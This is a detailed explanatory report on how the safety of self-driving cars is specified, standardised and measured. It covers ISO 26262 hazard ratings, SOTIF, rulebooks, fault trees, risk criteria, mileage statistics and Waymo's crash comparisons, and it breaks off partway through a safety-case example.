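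Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that estimates each person's risk on every path as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. It then applies five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to the person who is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

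The principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 3 and a passenger a risk of 1, while another gives each of them 2.5. The first path has the lower total, but the second is more equal and better for the person at greatest risk. The planner resolves such conflicts by weighting the principles. This makes explicit how risk is distributed, which a single rule against collisions doesn't do, but somebody still has to choose the weights and the acceptable maximum.

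A usable priority order needs a threshold for the same reason, and it has to be set separately, because "collisions first" is compatible with both one in a thousand and one in a billion. Whoever sets the threshold also has to state what it covers. A planner that looks three seconds ahead would divide a ten-minute wait into 200 periods, each with a collision probability of about 0.005 in a million. A threshold applied to each period separately would not account for the total probability over the wait, which is about one in a million.

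If a fleet has 10,000 cars that each make 20 manoeuvres a day, and each manoeuvre carries the full 2 in a million risk that the threshold allows, the fleet will have about 146 collisions a year. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a separate acceptance criterion. If a legislature puts human life at the top of the priority order but sets no limit, the manufacturer will have to choose one.

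## What do functional safety standards check, and what do they miss?

A planner can keep risk low only if the rest of the car carries out its plans. If the brake controller develops a short circuit, the car may stop suddenly on a motorway, whatever the planner's priority order. ISO 26262, the main standard for preventing such failures, applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the first phase of the work, in which engineers define the system, look for hazards and decide how strictly to guard against each one.

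### Rating a hazard

Engineers look for hazards by applying a list of guide words to each of the system's functions. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which analyses self-driving vehicles in a depot, uses four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For braking, one "more than intended" hazard is that the vehicle brakes fully with nothing ahead.

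The engineers then rate the hazard in a particular driving situation for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). ENSEMBLE's *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022), from a European project on trucks that follow one another in platoons, gives the standard's classes:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
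| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of operating time | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Monthly, or 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
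| 4 | – | Almost every drive, or over 10% of operating time | – |

Together the ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that adding the three numbers gives the same answer as the standard's lookup table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

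Suppose a fault makes a car brake fully at 120 km/h on a motorway, and another car is following one second behind, at a distance of 33 metres. ENSEMBLE assumes that an average attentive driver takes 1.55 seconds to react. Even if the second car then brakes as hard as the first, at 8 m/s², it hits the first car with a speed difference of about 45 km/h. The ratings are:

- **Exposure: E4.** Driving on a motorway with traffic behind takes up more than 10% of operating time.
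- **Controllability: C3.** Fewer than 90% of drivers in the second car would avoid the crash, and the driver of the first car can't release the brakes.
- **Severity: S3.** A crash between two cars might rate only S2, but the vehicle behind could be a loaded truck, and ENSEMBLE's analysts choose the higher class when in doubt.

The total is 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road safety agency, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D. They listed 201 driving situations and, as the standard requires, gave each hazard the strictest level that any situation produced.

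Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation. The rating does not include how often the brakes fail, because the rating is used to decide how much work should go into keeping that failure rate low.

The same hazard can get different levels in different systems. ENSEMBLE rated unintended braking only ASIL B in a platooning system that could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², had a driver in every truck, and kept a gap of at least 1.4 seconds between trucks.

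Ratings also depend on judgement. When Becker and colleagues considered faults in the braking system that cause unintended acceleration, one analyst rated a fast drive in heavy traffic C2 and another rated it C3. They agreed on severity and exposure, so their ratings led to ASILs one level apart. The published result is ASIL C, with a note that the analysts didn't reach consensus.

An analyst can also lower the level by describing a situation more narrowly. Driving on a motorway in heavy rain with a truck close behind may take up less than 1% of operating time. That exposure is rated E2, which lowers the total to 8, or ASIL B. Keeping the strictest level prevents this only if someone has rated the broader situation too.

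### Meeting the level

Engineers next write a safety goal for each hazard that has an ASIL. For unintended braking, Becker and colleagues wrote "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions." From eight such goals they derived 198 more detailed requirements for the control module, sensors, power supply and other parts. They also proposed tests in which engineers deliberately cause a fault, for example by sending a false braking request. The system should detect the fault, brake appropriately, move to a safe state and warn the driver.

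Electronic parts eventually wear out or break at random, so the standard sets numerical targets for hardware. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip manufacturer, lists three for ASIL D:

- The design must tolerate or control at least 99% of single faults that could otherwise violate the safety goal, weighted by how likely each fault is.
- It must prevent at least 90% of relevant faults from staying hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous.
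- Random hardware failures may violate the safety goal at most 10 times per billion hours of operation.

The last target is one failure per 100 million hours. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, hardware at this limit would cause unintended braking about four times a year across the fleet. The limit for ASIL B and C is ten times higher. According to Infineon, another chip manufacturer, the standard also allows a second method of evaluating random failures instead of this hourly rate.

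Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Engineers have no generally accepted way to measure how often that will happen. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that software safety therefore relies on development methods that worked in past projects and have been collected in the standards. A higher ASIL calls for more rigorous methods. A company can therefore call its software "ASIL D" if it followed the strictest set of methods, even if nobody has measured a failure rate of one per 100 million hours.

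### When no driver can take over

Many of these ratings depend on a driver who can correct the system's mistakes. Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety framework behind a BMW driving system, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. No driver can hold the car in its lane against a violent jerk of the steering, so preventing one is rated ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force can do this without any information about the road. If the assistant instead drifts gently out of the lane because its camera misread the markings, the driver can steer back, and ISO 26262 usually requires no special measures. The complicated part of the system, which interprets camera images, therefore never has to meet the ASIL D requirements.

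Without a driver, a gentle drift can end in a head-on collision too. The hazard's controllability rating then moves from C1 to C3, which adds two to the total and raises ASIL B to ASIL D. The perception software itself must then meet demanding requirements, because no simple limiter can tell a wrong lane change from a right one.

Some controllability remains, since the definition includes passengers and people near the vehicle. A pedestrian might jump out of the way, but it would be hard to argue that 90% of pedestrians could.

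The work grew considerably in ENSEMBLE's second analysis, which considered a platoon where only the first truck has a driver and the others follow as little as 0.3 seconds apart. The version with a driver in every truck had 43 combinations of malfunction and situation, which led to a single safety goal at ASIL B. The automated version had 208 combinations and 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D. The increase comes from the much smaller gaps as well as the missing drivers, because smaller gaps would make braking faults more dangerous. ENSEMBLE never built the automated version, so its ratings are theoretical.

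Automation also changes what counts as a safe response to a fault. A driver assistance system can often switch itself off and warn the driver. If an automated driving system switches itself off at 120 km/h, nobody is driving, so the car must keep enough braking, steering and perception working to bring itself to a stop. This often requires a second power supply or controller.

Engineers can partly compensate for the missing driver by changing where and how the vehicle operates. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) applied ISO 26262 to an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The depot study adopted their procedure and rated its hazards separately for speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and for depots with and without restrictions on pedestrians. A depot can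 use fences and low speed limits to reduce the need for a driver, but fencing off pedestrians isn't possible across a city.

### Dangerous without a fault

If a self-driving car brakes fully on a motorway when the road ahead is clear, the driver behind may crash into it, whatever caused the braking. Werling and colleagues list four possible causes: a programming error, a flipped bit in a chip, a learned component that misclassifies an object, and an ordinary error in estimating an object's position or motion. The first two are faults as ISO 26262 defines them, but the other two can occur even when every part is working as its engineers built it.

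ISO 26262 explicitly excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. It also starts from a description of the intended function and assumes that this description is safe. In another example from Werling and colleagues, the description doesn't include slowing down for potholes. A car that hits one at full speed has therefore not malfunctioned, and the analysis misses the problem.

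Even a good description can be impossible to meet every time. Suppose the car must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Werling and colleagues say that no current perception system does this with certainty, and that intensive testing will always find exceptions. Under ISO 26262, engineers should correct each error they find. That works for programming mistakes, but a neural network will still make some errors no matter how much they retrain it.

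ISO 21448 covers these dangers under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). ISO (2022) distinguishes two sources of danger besides failures: insufficiencies of specification, such as the missing rule about potholes, and insufficiencies of performance, such as the missed pedestrian. Engineers look for the *triggering conditions* that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For example, a radar may have trouble telling a metal sign above the road from a stopped vehicle. This weakness is harmless until the car comes over a hill with a sign straight ahead, a triggering condition that makes the car brake when nothing is in its way.

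The standard divides all driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: engineers have tested the car under ordinary signs, and it doesn't brake | Area 2: engineers know that it brakes for signs just over a hill |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would handle a truck carrying a road sign, but nobody has thought of testing it | Area 3: the car would brake for that truck, and nobody has thought of testing it |

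Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the car or restricting its use, and then testing the known scenarios again. They shrink Area 3 by using varied simulations and long drives on public roads to find scenarios that nobody has listed. Whatever they find moves into one of the known areas.

Restricting use is often the most effective measure. An example system in the BMW framework drives only in motorway traffic jams and hands over to the driver in rain and before roadworks. But Werling and colleagues note that people may also crash less often in the easier conditions that remain. If so, developers who promise to be safer than human drivers have to meet a stricter standard there.

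Nobody can prove that Area 3 is empty, so the developer sets a *validation target*, for example a maximum rate of false braking that the car must demonstrate before release. Werling and colleagues' formula for a continuing situation shows how to derive such a rate from an acceptable rate of injury:

injury rate = share of time in the situation × rate of the dangerous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury in a collision

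Suppose a company accepts one serious injury from false braking per billion hours of driving. Another vehicle is close behind 10% of the time, half of the false braking events in that situation lead to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. Multiplying the billion hours by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 5 million, so the car may brake falsely no more than once per 5 million hours spent with a vehicle close behind.

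For a supervised lane-keeping assistant, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure per 1,000 hours could be acceptable. A company can check that rate with ordinary road tests, but checking a rate of one failure per 5 million hours the same way would take a large fleet and years of driving. ISO 21448 therefore suggests dividing the target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues mainly criticize the standard for being vague about how to do this.

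### Standards for AI and for the whole driving system

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to components that learn from data. Its subjects include data quality, safeguards in the design, and evidence of safety throughout the component's life, according to *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, a guide from Foretellix, which sells testing software. To assess data quality, for instance, engineers can check whether a network's training images include enough cyclists at dusk.

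ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set the error rates an AI component has to meet. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive those rates from the vehicle's acceptable risk. ISO 21448 is vague about that step, so a company could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still train a network to meet an error rate that nobody has properly justified.

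ISO/TS 5083 covers the automated driving system as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes it as adding principles for safe design, criteria for acceptable risk, measures for validation, and monitoring after release. It also calls for a safety case for the particular driving feature and its environment. Safety cases are the main subject of a separate standard, UL 4600. Mudunuri and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient alone for systems that take over the whole driving task.

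ISO is revising ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as change management and checks on software tools, is due to open on 14 October 2026, as is the ballot on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware. In January 2024, UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would be published in 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed updating. The draft of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance, so the new edition seems unlikely to cover what ISO 21448 does.

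### A rulebook as the specification

The SOTIF process begins with a description of what the system should do. For an airbag, one sentence may be enough: if the crash is moderate or severe, inflate. Collin, Bilka and colleagues argue in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) that a car's behavior in city traffic can't be described this way, because there are far too many combinations of roads, vehicles, people and movements, and even a long list of such sentences would leave gaps and contradictions.

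Collin and colleagues propose using a rulebook instead. Its rules and priorities stay the same in every scenario, so it can rank the available paths even in one that its writers never imagined. Collin and colleagues worked for a joint venture between Hyundai and Aptiv, the company that developed rulebooks, so they had an interest in the method. But they are right that ISO 21448 requires a specification and doesn't explain how to write one for driving.

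The example has three rules, in order of priority: the car should keep clear of other objects, stay in its lane, and reach its destination in zero time. The last rule is impossible to obey, but it makes faster paths score better. A parked car is in the way, and the automated car can stop behind it, drive straight past it too closely, or move to the left.

If the lane is wide, moving left breaks neither of the first two rules, so it ranks first. Stopping comes second because it takes longer, and passing too closely comes last. If the lane is narrow, moving left means crossing a double line, so stopping ranks first and the car waits indefinitely. The same three rules produce different behaviour in the two streets, without a separate instruction for each lane width.

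Collin and colleagues accept that developers may not want a car that waits forever. They suggest requiring less clearance at low speed, so that the car can creep past an obstacle. This would work if the obstacle were a car parked at the side of a narrow lane. If a double-parked truck filled the lane, the engineers would have to change the order of the rules. Their suggested test criterion has a similar weakness. A path passes if it breaks neither of the first two rules, so a car that never moves again would pass.

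The rulebook is useful at each stage of the SOTIF process. Before anybody builds a planner, developers can apply the rulebook to many recorded or simulated paths and check that it ranks them sensibly. This lets them tell a bad specification from a planner that fails to follow a good one. Testers can then use the rulebook to score the car's behavior in known hazardous scenarios (Area 2). When they search for unknown ones (Area 3), they can see which rules the car breaks most often and look for more scenarios in which it breaks them. If the car often passes objects too closely, for instance, testers will see this long before it hits one.

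This is a better specification than a list of scenarios, but engineers discover what the rules lack only by looking at particular scenarios, as with the stuck car in Xiao and colleagues' simulation. Collin and colleagues also limit the proposal to path planning with perfect information and say their method can't demonstrate safety by itself. The rulebook doesn't specify an error rate for the camera or a validation target for the car.

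### What conformity establishes

A company that conforms to ISO 26262 has searched systematically for dangerous malfunctions, ranked them, and put more effort into controlling the higher-ranked ones. For hardware, it has also estimated failure rates and compared them with a target. This matters because a loose connector can override a planner's good decisions. Some risk remains, and Becker and colleagues explain that the industry's standards treat it as acceptable.

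Conformity also doesn't show that the car's decisions are right. Becker and colleagues' analysis includes faults in transmitting a braking request to the brake controller, but excludes failures that cause other systems to send a wrong request. A braking system that meets ASIL D can therefore correctly carry out a mistaken command, such as stopping the car because the automated driving system mistook a shadow for a wall.

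ISO 21448 extends the search to such mistakes, but following its process doesn't guarantee that a neural network misses few enough pedestrians. The developer still has to choose and justify a target and produce evidence that the network meets it. Neither standard settles whether a car should cross a solid line to pass a truck. An engineer can specify that the car crosses or that it waits, and build a car that conforms either way.

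Defenders of the standards can reply that critics are faulting ISO 26262 for omitting something outside its scope. The standard excludes nominal performance and allows other standards to complement it. Werling and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of the gaps, still kept the existing standards in their safety framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. They first identify dangerous behaviour regardless of its cause, so false braking doesn't need two separate analyses. Engineers then build hardware and software under ISO 26262 and learned components under ISO/PAS 8800. Finally, statistical simulation estimates whether the remaining errors add up to an acceptable risk for the whole car.

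This is a good answer to the claim that the standards are obsolete. BMW obtained regulatory approval for the system, although the account comes from people who helped build the framework. The system is also easy to specify, because it drives at no more than 60 km/h on roads without cyclists, and a driver is available to take over. The paper's example of such a system follows the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so its engineers never had to decide when it may cross a solid line.

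## How is the risk measured, and how much driving would prove it low?

Until a fleet has driven far enough to count its crashes, engineers have to calculate its risk. *Probabilistic risk assessment* does this by combining the probabilities of the causes of harm. An acceptance criterion sets how much risk is allowed.

### A small fault tree

A *fault tree* starts from the event to avoid and works down to its causes. If several causes must occur together, the engineer joins them with an AND gate and, provided they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause can produce the event alone, the engineer joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

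Suppose the car behind the double-parked truck pulls out in front of a cyclist only if its camera and lidar both miss her, and that each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both miss once in a million encounters.

They probably don't fail independently, because thick fog can defeat both. If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats the other sensor too, the tree needs an OR gate with two branches:

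- A shared cause defeats both sensors: 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million.
- The sensors miss her for separate reasons: (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million.

Both sensors now miss her about 51 times in a million. Adding a third sensor only lowers the total to 50 if the fog also makes it miss her. Reducing the shared causes from 5% to 1% of misses instead lowers the total to 11.

If, as before, the car meets this scene once every 1,000 kilometres and half the misses injure somebody, it would cause one injury per 2 billion kilometres with independent sensors. Including the shared causes raises the rate to one per 39 million kilometres.

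Engineers can measure the 5% without waiting for accidents. In a million test encounters with obstacles, the camera would miss about 1,000. The lidar would also miss about 51 of those if the sensors share causes of failure as assumed, but only about one if they share none. However, a test reveals only the shared causes that occur during it, and a fault tree omits any cause that nobody has thought of.

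### Three ways to set the limit

The most common criterion is a *positive risk balance*, which means that the ADS is safer than human drivers. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), people usually take this to mean a lower death rate, but a credible target should also consider injuries, the conditions in the car's own operational design domain, and whether pedestrians and cyclists face more risk.

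The second criterion, used in British safety law, is that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. The developer has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a $500 sensor on each of 10,000 cars would prevent ten serious injuries, the sensors would cost $500,000 per injury prevented. The company might have to fit them even if its cars were already safer than human drivers, depending on how much preventing a serious injury is judged to be worth.

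Warg and colleagues proposed a *quantitative risk norm*, which sets a separate limit on how often each class of harm may occur. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies this to collisions with pedestrians. It sets a minimum average time between collisions for each range of impact speeds. Dividing the average time between encounters by that minimum gives the permitted probability of a collision per encounter.

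Suppose the norm permits one fast impact per 10 million hours. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car every 100 hours in a city, the norm allows a fast impact with one in 100,000 of them. If this happens every 10,000 hours on a highway, it allows one in 1,000. A car that can't meet the city figure can drive more slowly where somebody might step out.

These criteria can disagree. In another invented example, the figures are injuries per billion kilometres:

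| People injured | Human drivers | ADS | Budget under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Walking or cycling | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 70 | – |

The ADS has a positive risk balance overall, but it injures twice as many pedestrians and cyclists as the norm allows. The table can't show whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because that depends on what the next improvement would cost.

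The risk norm protects people outside the car better than the other two, because the company can't offset injuries to pedestrians with fewer injuries to passengers. But it makes the evidence harder to collect, because each class of harm is rarer than harm overall.

### The mileage problem

In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safe from its crash record alone. US traffic then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is approximately e^(−*rn*).

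To be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3.0 / *r* = 3.0 × 100 million / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the research, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

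Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers can fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Demonstrating an improvement of a particular size takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo of 5 to 30 billion miles. It criticises their use of a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

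Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, replied that nobody develops a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that their fleet has a tenth of the human death rate, but think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, their estimate of that 10% chance should fall to about 4%. So a much shorter distance can be useful, provided the engineers had good reasons for their initial 90% confidence.

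### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It drove more than 90 million of those miles in 2026, judging by the December total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

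The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent.

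Waymo updates these results online with the same basic method. The figures to June 2026 count crashes regardless of fault:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
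| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact, and the counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's percentages.

They reflect only chance, and the choice of human benchmark may matter more. Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

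The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Human crash rates are higher at night, so the comparison could make a taxi fleet that works late look less safe than it is. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, sets out to build human benchmarks by hour and day. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reports that *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which published the 2025 comparison, has accepted two new Waymo studies on time and location.

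CleanTechnica also objects that Waymo should compare its cars with newer human-driven ones, which have better safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made this comparison in a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

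### An outside check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They released it as a preprint in July 2026 and have submitted it to a journal.

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, but federal rules required Waymo to report even slight contact. The researchers therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes involving various companies' cars, and they kept only those.

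Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, though this difference could be due to chance. The smaller reduction in being hit from behind may explain why rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's own table.

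The results for cyclists are much less certain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it. The single crash with a pedestrian is equally uninformative. Later figures are better evidence on both, but they come from Waymo itself.

The choice of benchmark has an even larger effect in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo concentrates on the parts of the city where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than the first benchmark and about 76% fewer than the second. The evidence therefore seems strong enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes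 than human drivers there, but not to give a precise percentage.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. By a rough calculation, the injury crash rate would still have been about 74% below the human rate if crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones.

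This check isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports, and Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it can't show how often cars crash.

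Waymo's safety record also can't be assumed to apply to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human-driven ride-hailing. Waymo's crash rate was below the human drivers' rate, and Cruise's was well above it.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

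Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't by themselves pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires driving a certain distance without any deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It groups them with nonfatal crashes in a category that contains three crashes, so anywhere from zero to three of those could have been fatal.

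Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.1 would be expected over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been no safer than those drivers, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a fatal crash.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six such crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, that would be good evidence that they were safer, but two would fall just short of the usual 5% standard. The conclusion could therefore depend on a single crash in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

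The low rate of serious injuries is encouraging, but it can't prove that the risk of death is low, because a new type of car might have unusual crashes that are rare but often fatal. Both comparisons also leave out freeways. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the car and the people around it.

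### What an average can hide

Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on their study, called the human standard far too low.

Waymo replies that comparing its cars with everyone on the road measures their effect on safety today, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if excluding bad drivers halved the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reported rate would still be 64% below that halved rate.

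Koopman and the law professor William Widen object to relying on average risk at all. In work that includes *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they argue that a good average can hide risk shifted onto pedestrians, can be used to excuse negligent driving, and may not apply after the software changes.

Waymo can answer the first by reporting separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists, which suggest that their risk has fallen too. Only a company that publishes such figures and has driven far enough to make them meaningful can give this answer. A regulator that accepted a lower total from a new company could miss the kind of shift shown in the invented table.

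Average injury rates don't reflect negligent driving unless somebody gets hurt. This applies even to a serious violation such as passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's driverless cars have done. A human driver who runs a red light, by contrast, gets a ticket even after 30 years without a crash. Defenders of average risk can reply that it tracks how many people get hurt, and that keeping a safer fleet off the road because of occasional violations could lead to more injuries. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than humans could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

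That is a good argument against demanding perfect cars, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. The company can usually fix the fault, or avoid the places where it occurs, while most of the fleet keeps driving. It can find such faults early by counting rule violations, but the count doesn't show how many people will be hurt.

The objection about software is the hardest to answer with crash statistics. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes but had driven only 5 million of the 271.3 million miles, the overall rate would rise by about 2%, too little to notice. Waymo replies that researchers commonly group different versions of a safety technology, and that it evaluates each release before deployment.

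Crash data can still provide a quick check on common injuries. Waymo's fleet averaged roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars fewer than 3. If the whole fleet used a new release, a week would probably be enough to show that it was still safer than human drivers. To show the same for deaths, the release would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, based on the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study. That would take about eight months, and Waymo might well have replaced the release by then.

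## How does a safety case argue that a vehicle is safe enough?

A company that replaces its software every few months has to approve each version long before it has enough crash data to estimate how often that version kills people. It has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, test drives, fault trees, proofs about the planner and the record of earlier versions. The company explains in its safety case why this evidence is good enough.

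### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops within 16 metres from 40 km/h". The evidence might be records of 500 braking tests, and the argument is the reason those tests support the claim, for instance that they included worn tyres and wet roads. Engineers divide a large claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support directly with evidence.

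Wagner and Carlan (2024) point out in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety case arguments are usually inductive, which means true premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. For example, if a vehicle has stopped safely five hundred times, it is likely to stop safely the next time. A proof about safe distances, by contrast, guarantees its result if its assumptions hold.

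Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle, called a goal, contains a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how the engineers divided that claim into smaller ones. A circle, called a solution, refers to a piece of evidence, and a rounded box gives context, such as the ODD or the definition of a term. Arrows lead from the main claim at the top down to the evidence.

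### One branch in full

Suppose a company claims that its car yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings in its ODD, which is mapped city streets with speed limits up to 40 km/h. "Yields" means that nobody who is on the crossing or stepping onto it has to stop, hurry or step back because of the car. No car will manage this every time, so the company sets a limit of one failure per 10,000 encounters. Its strategy is to examine each stage of an encounter, from the map to the brakes, and then test the complete car. The figures in this example are invented.

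| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The definition of yielding fits local law and pedestrians' expectations | A legal review, and pedestrians' ratings of recorded encounters |
| The car knows where the crossings are | A street survey of all 1,200 crossings, compared with the car's map |
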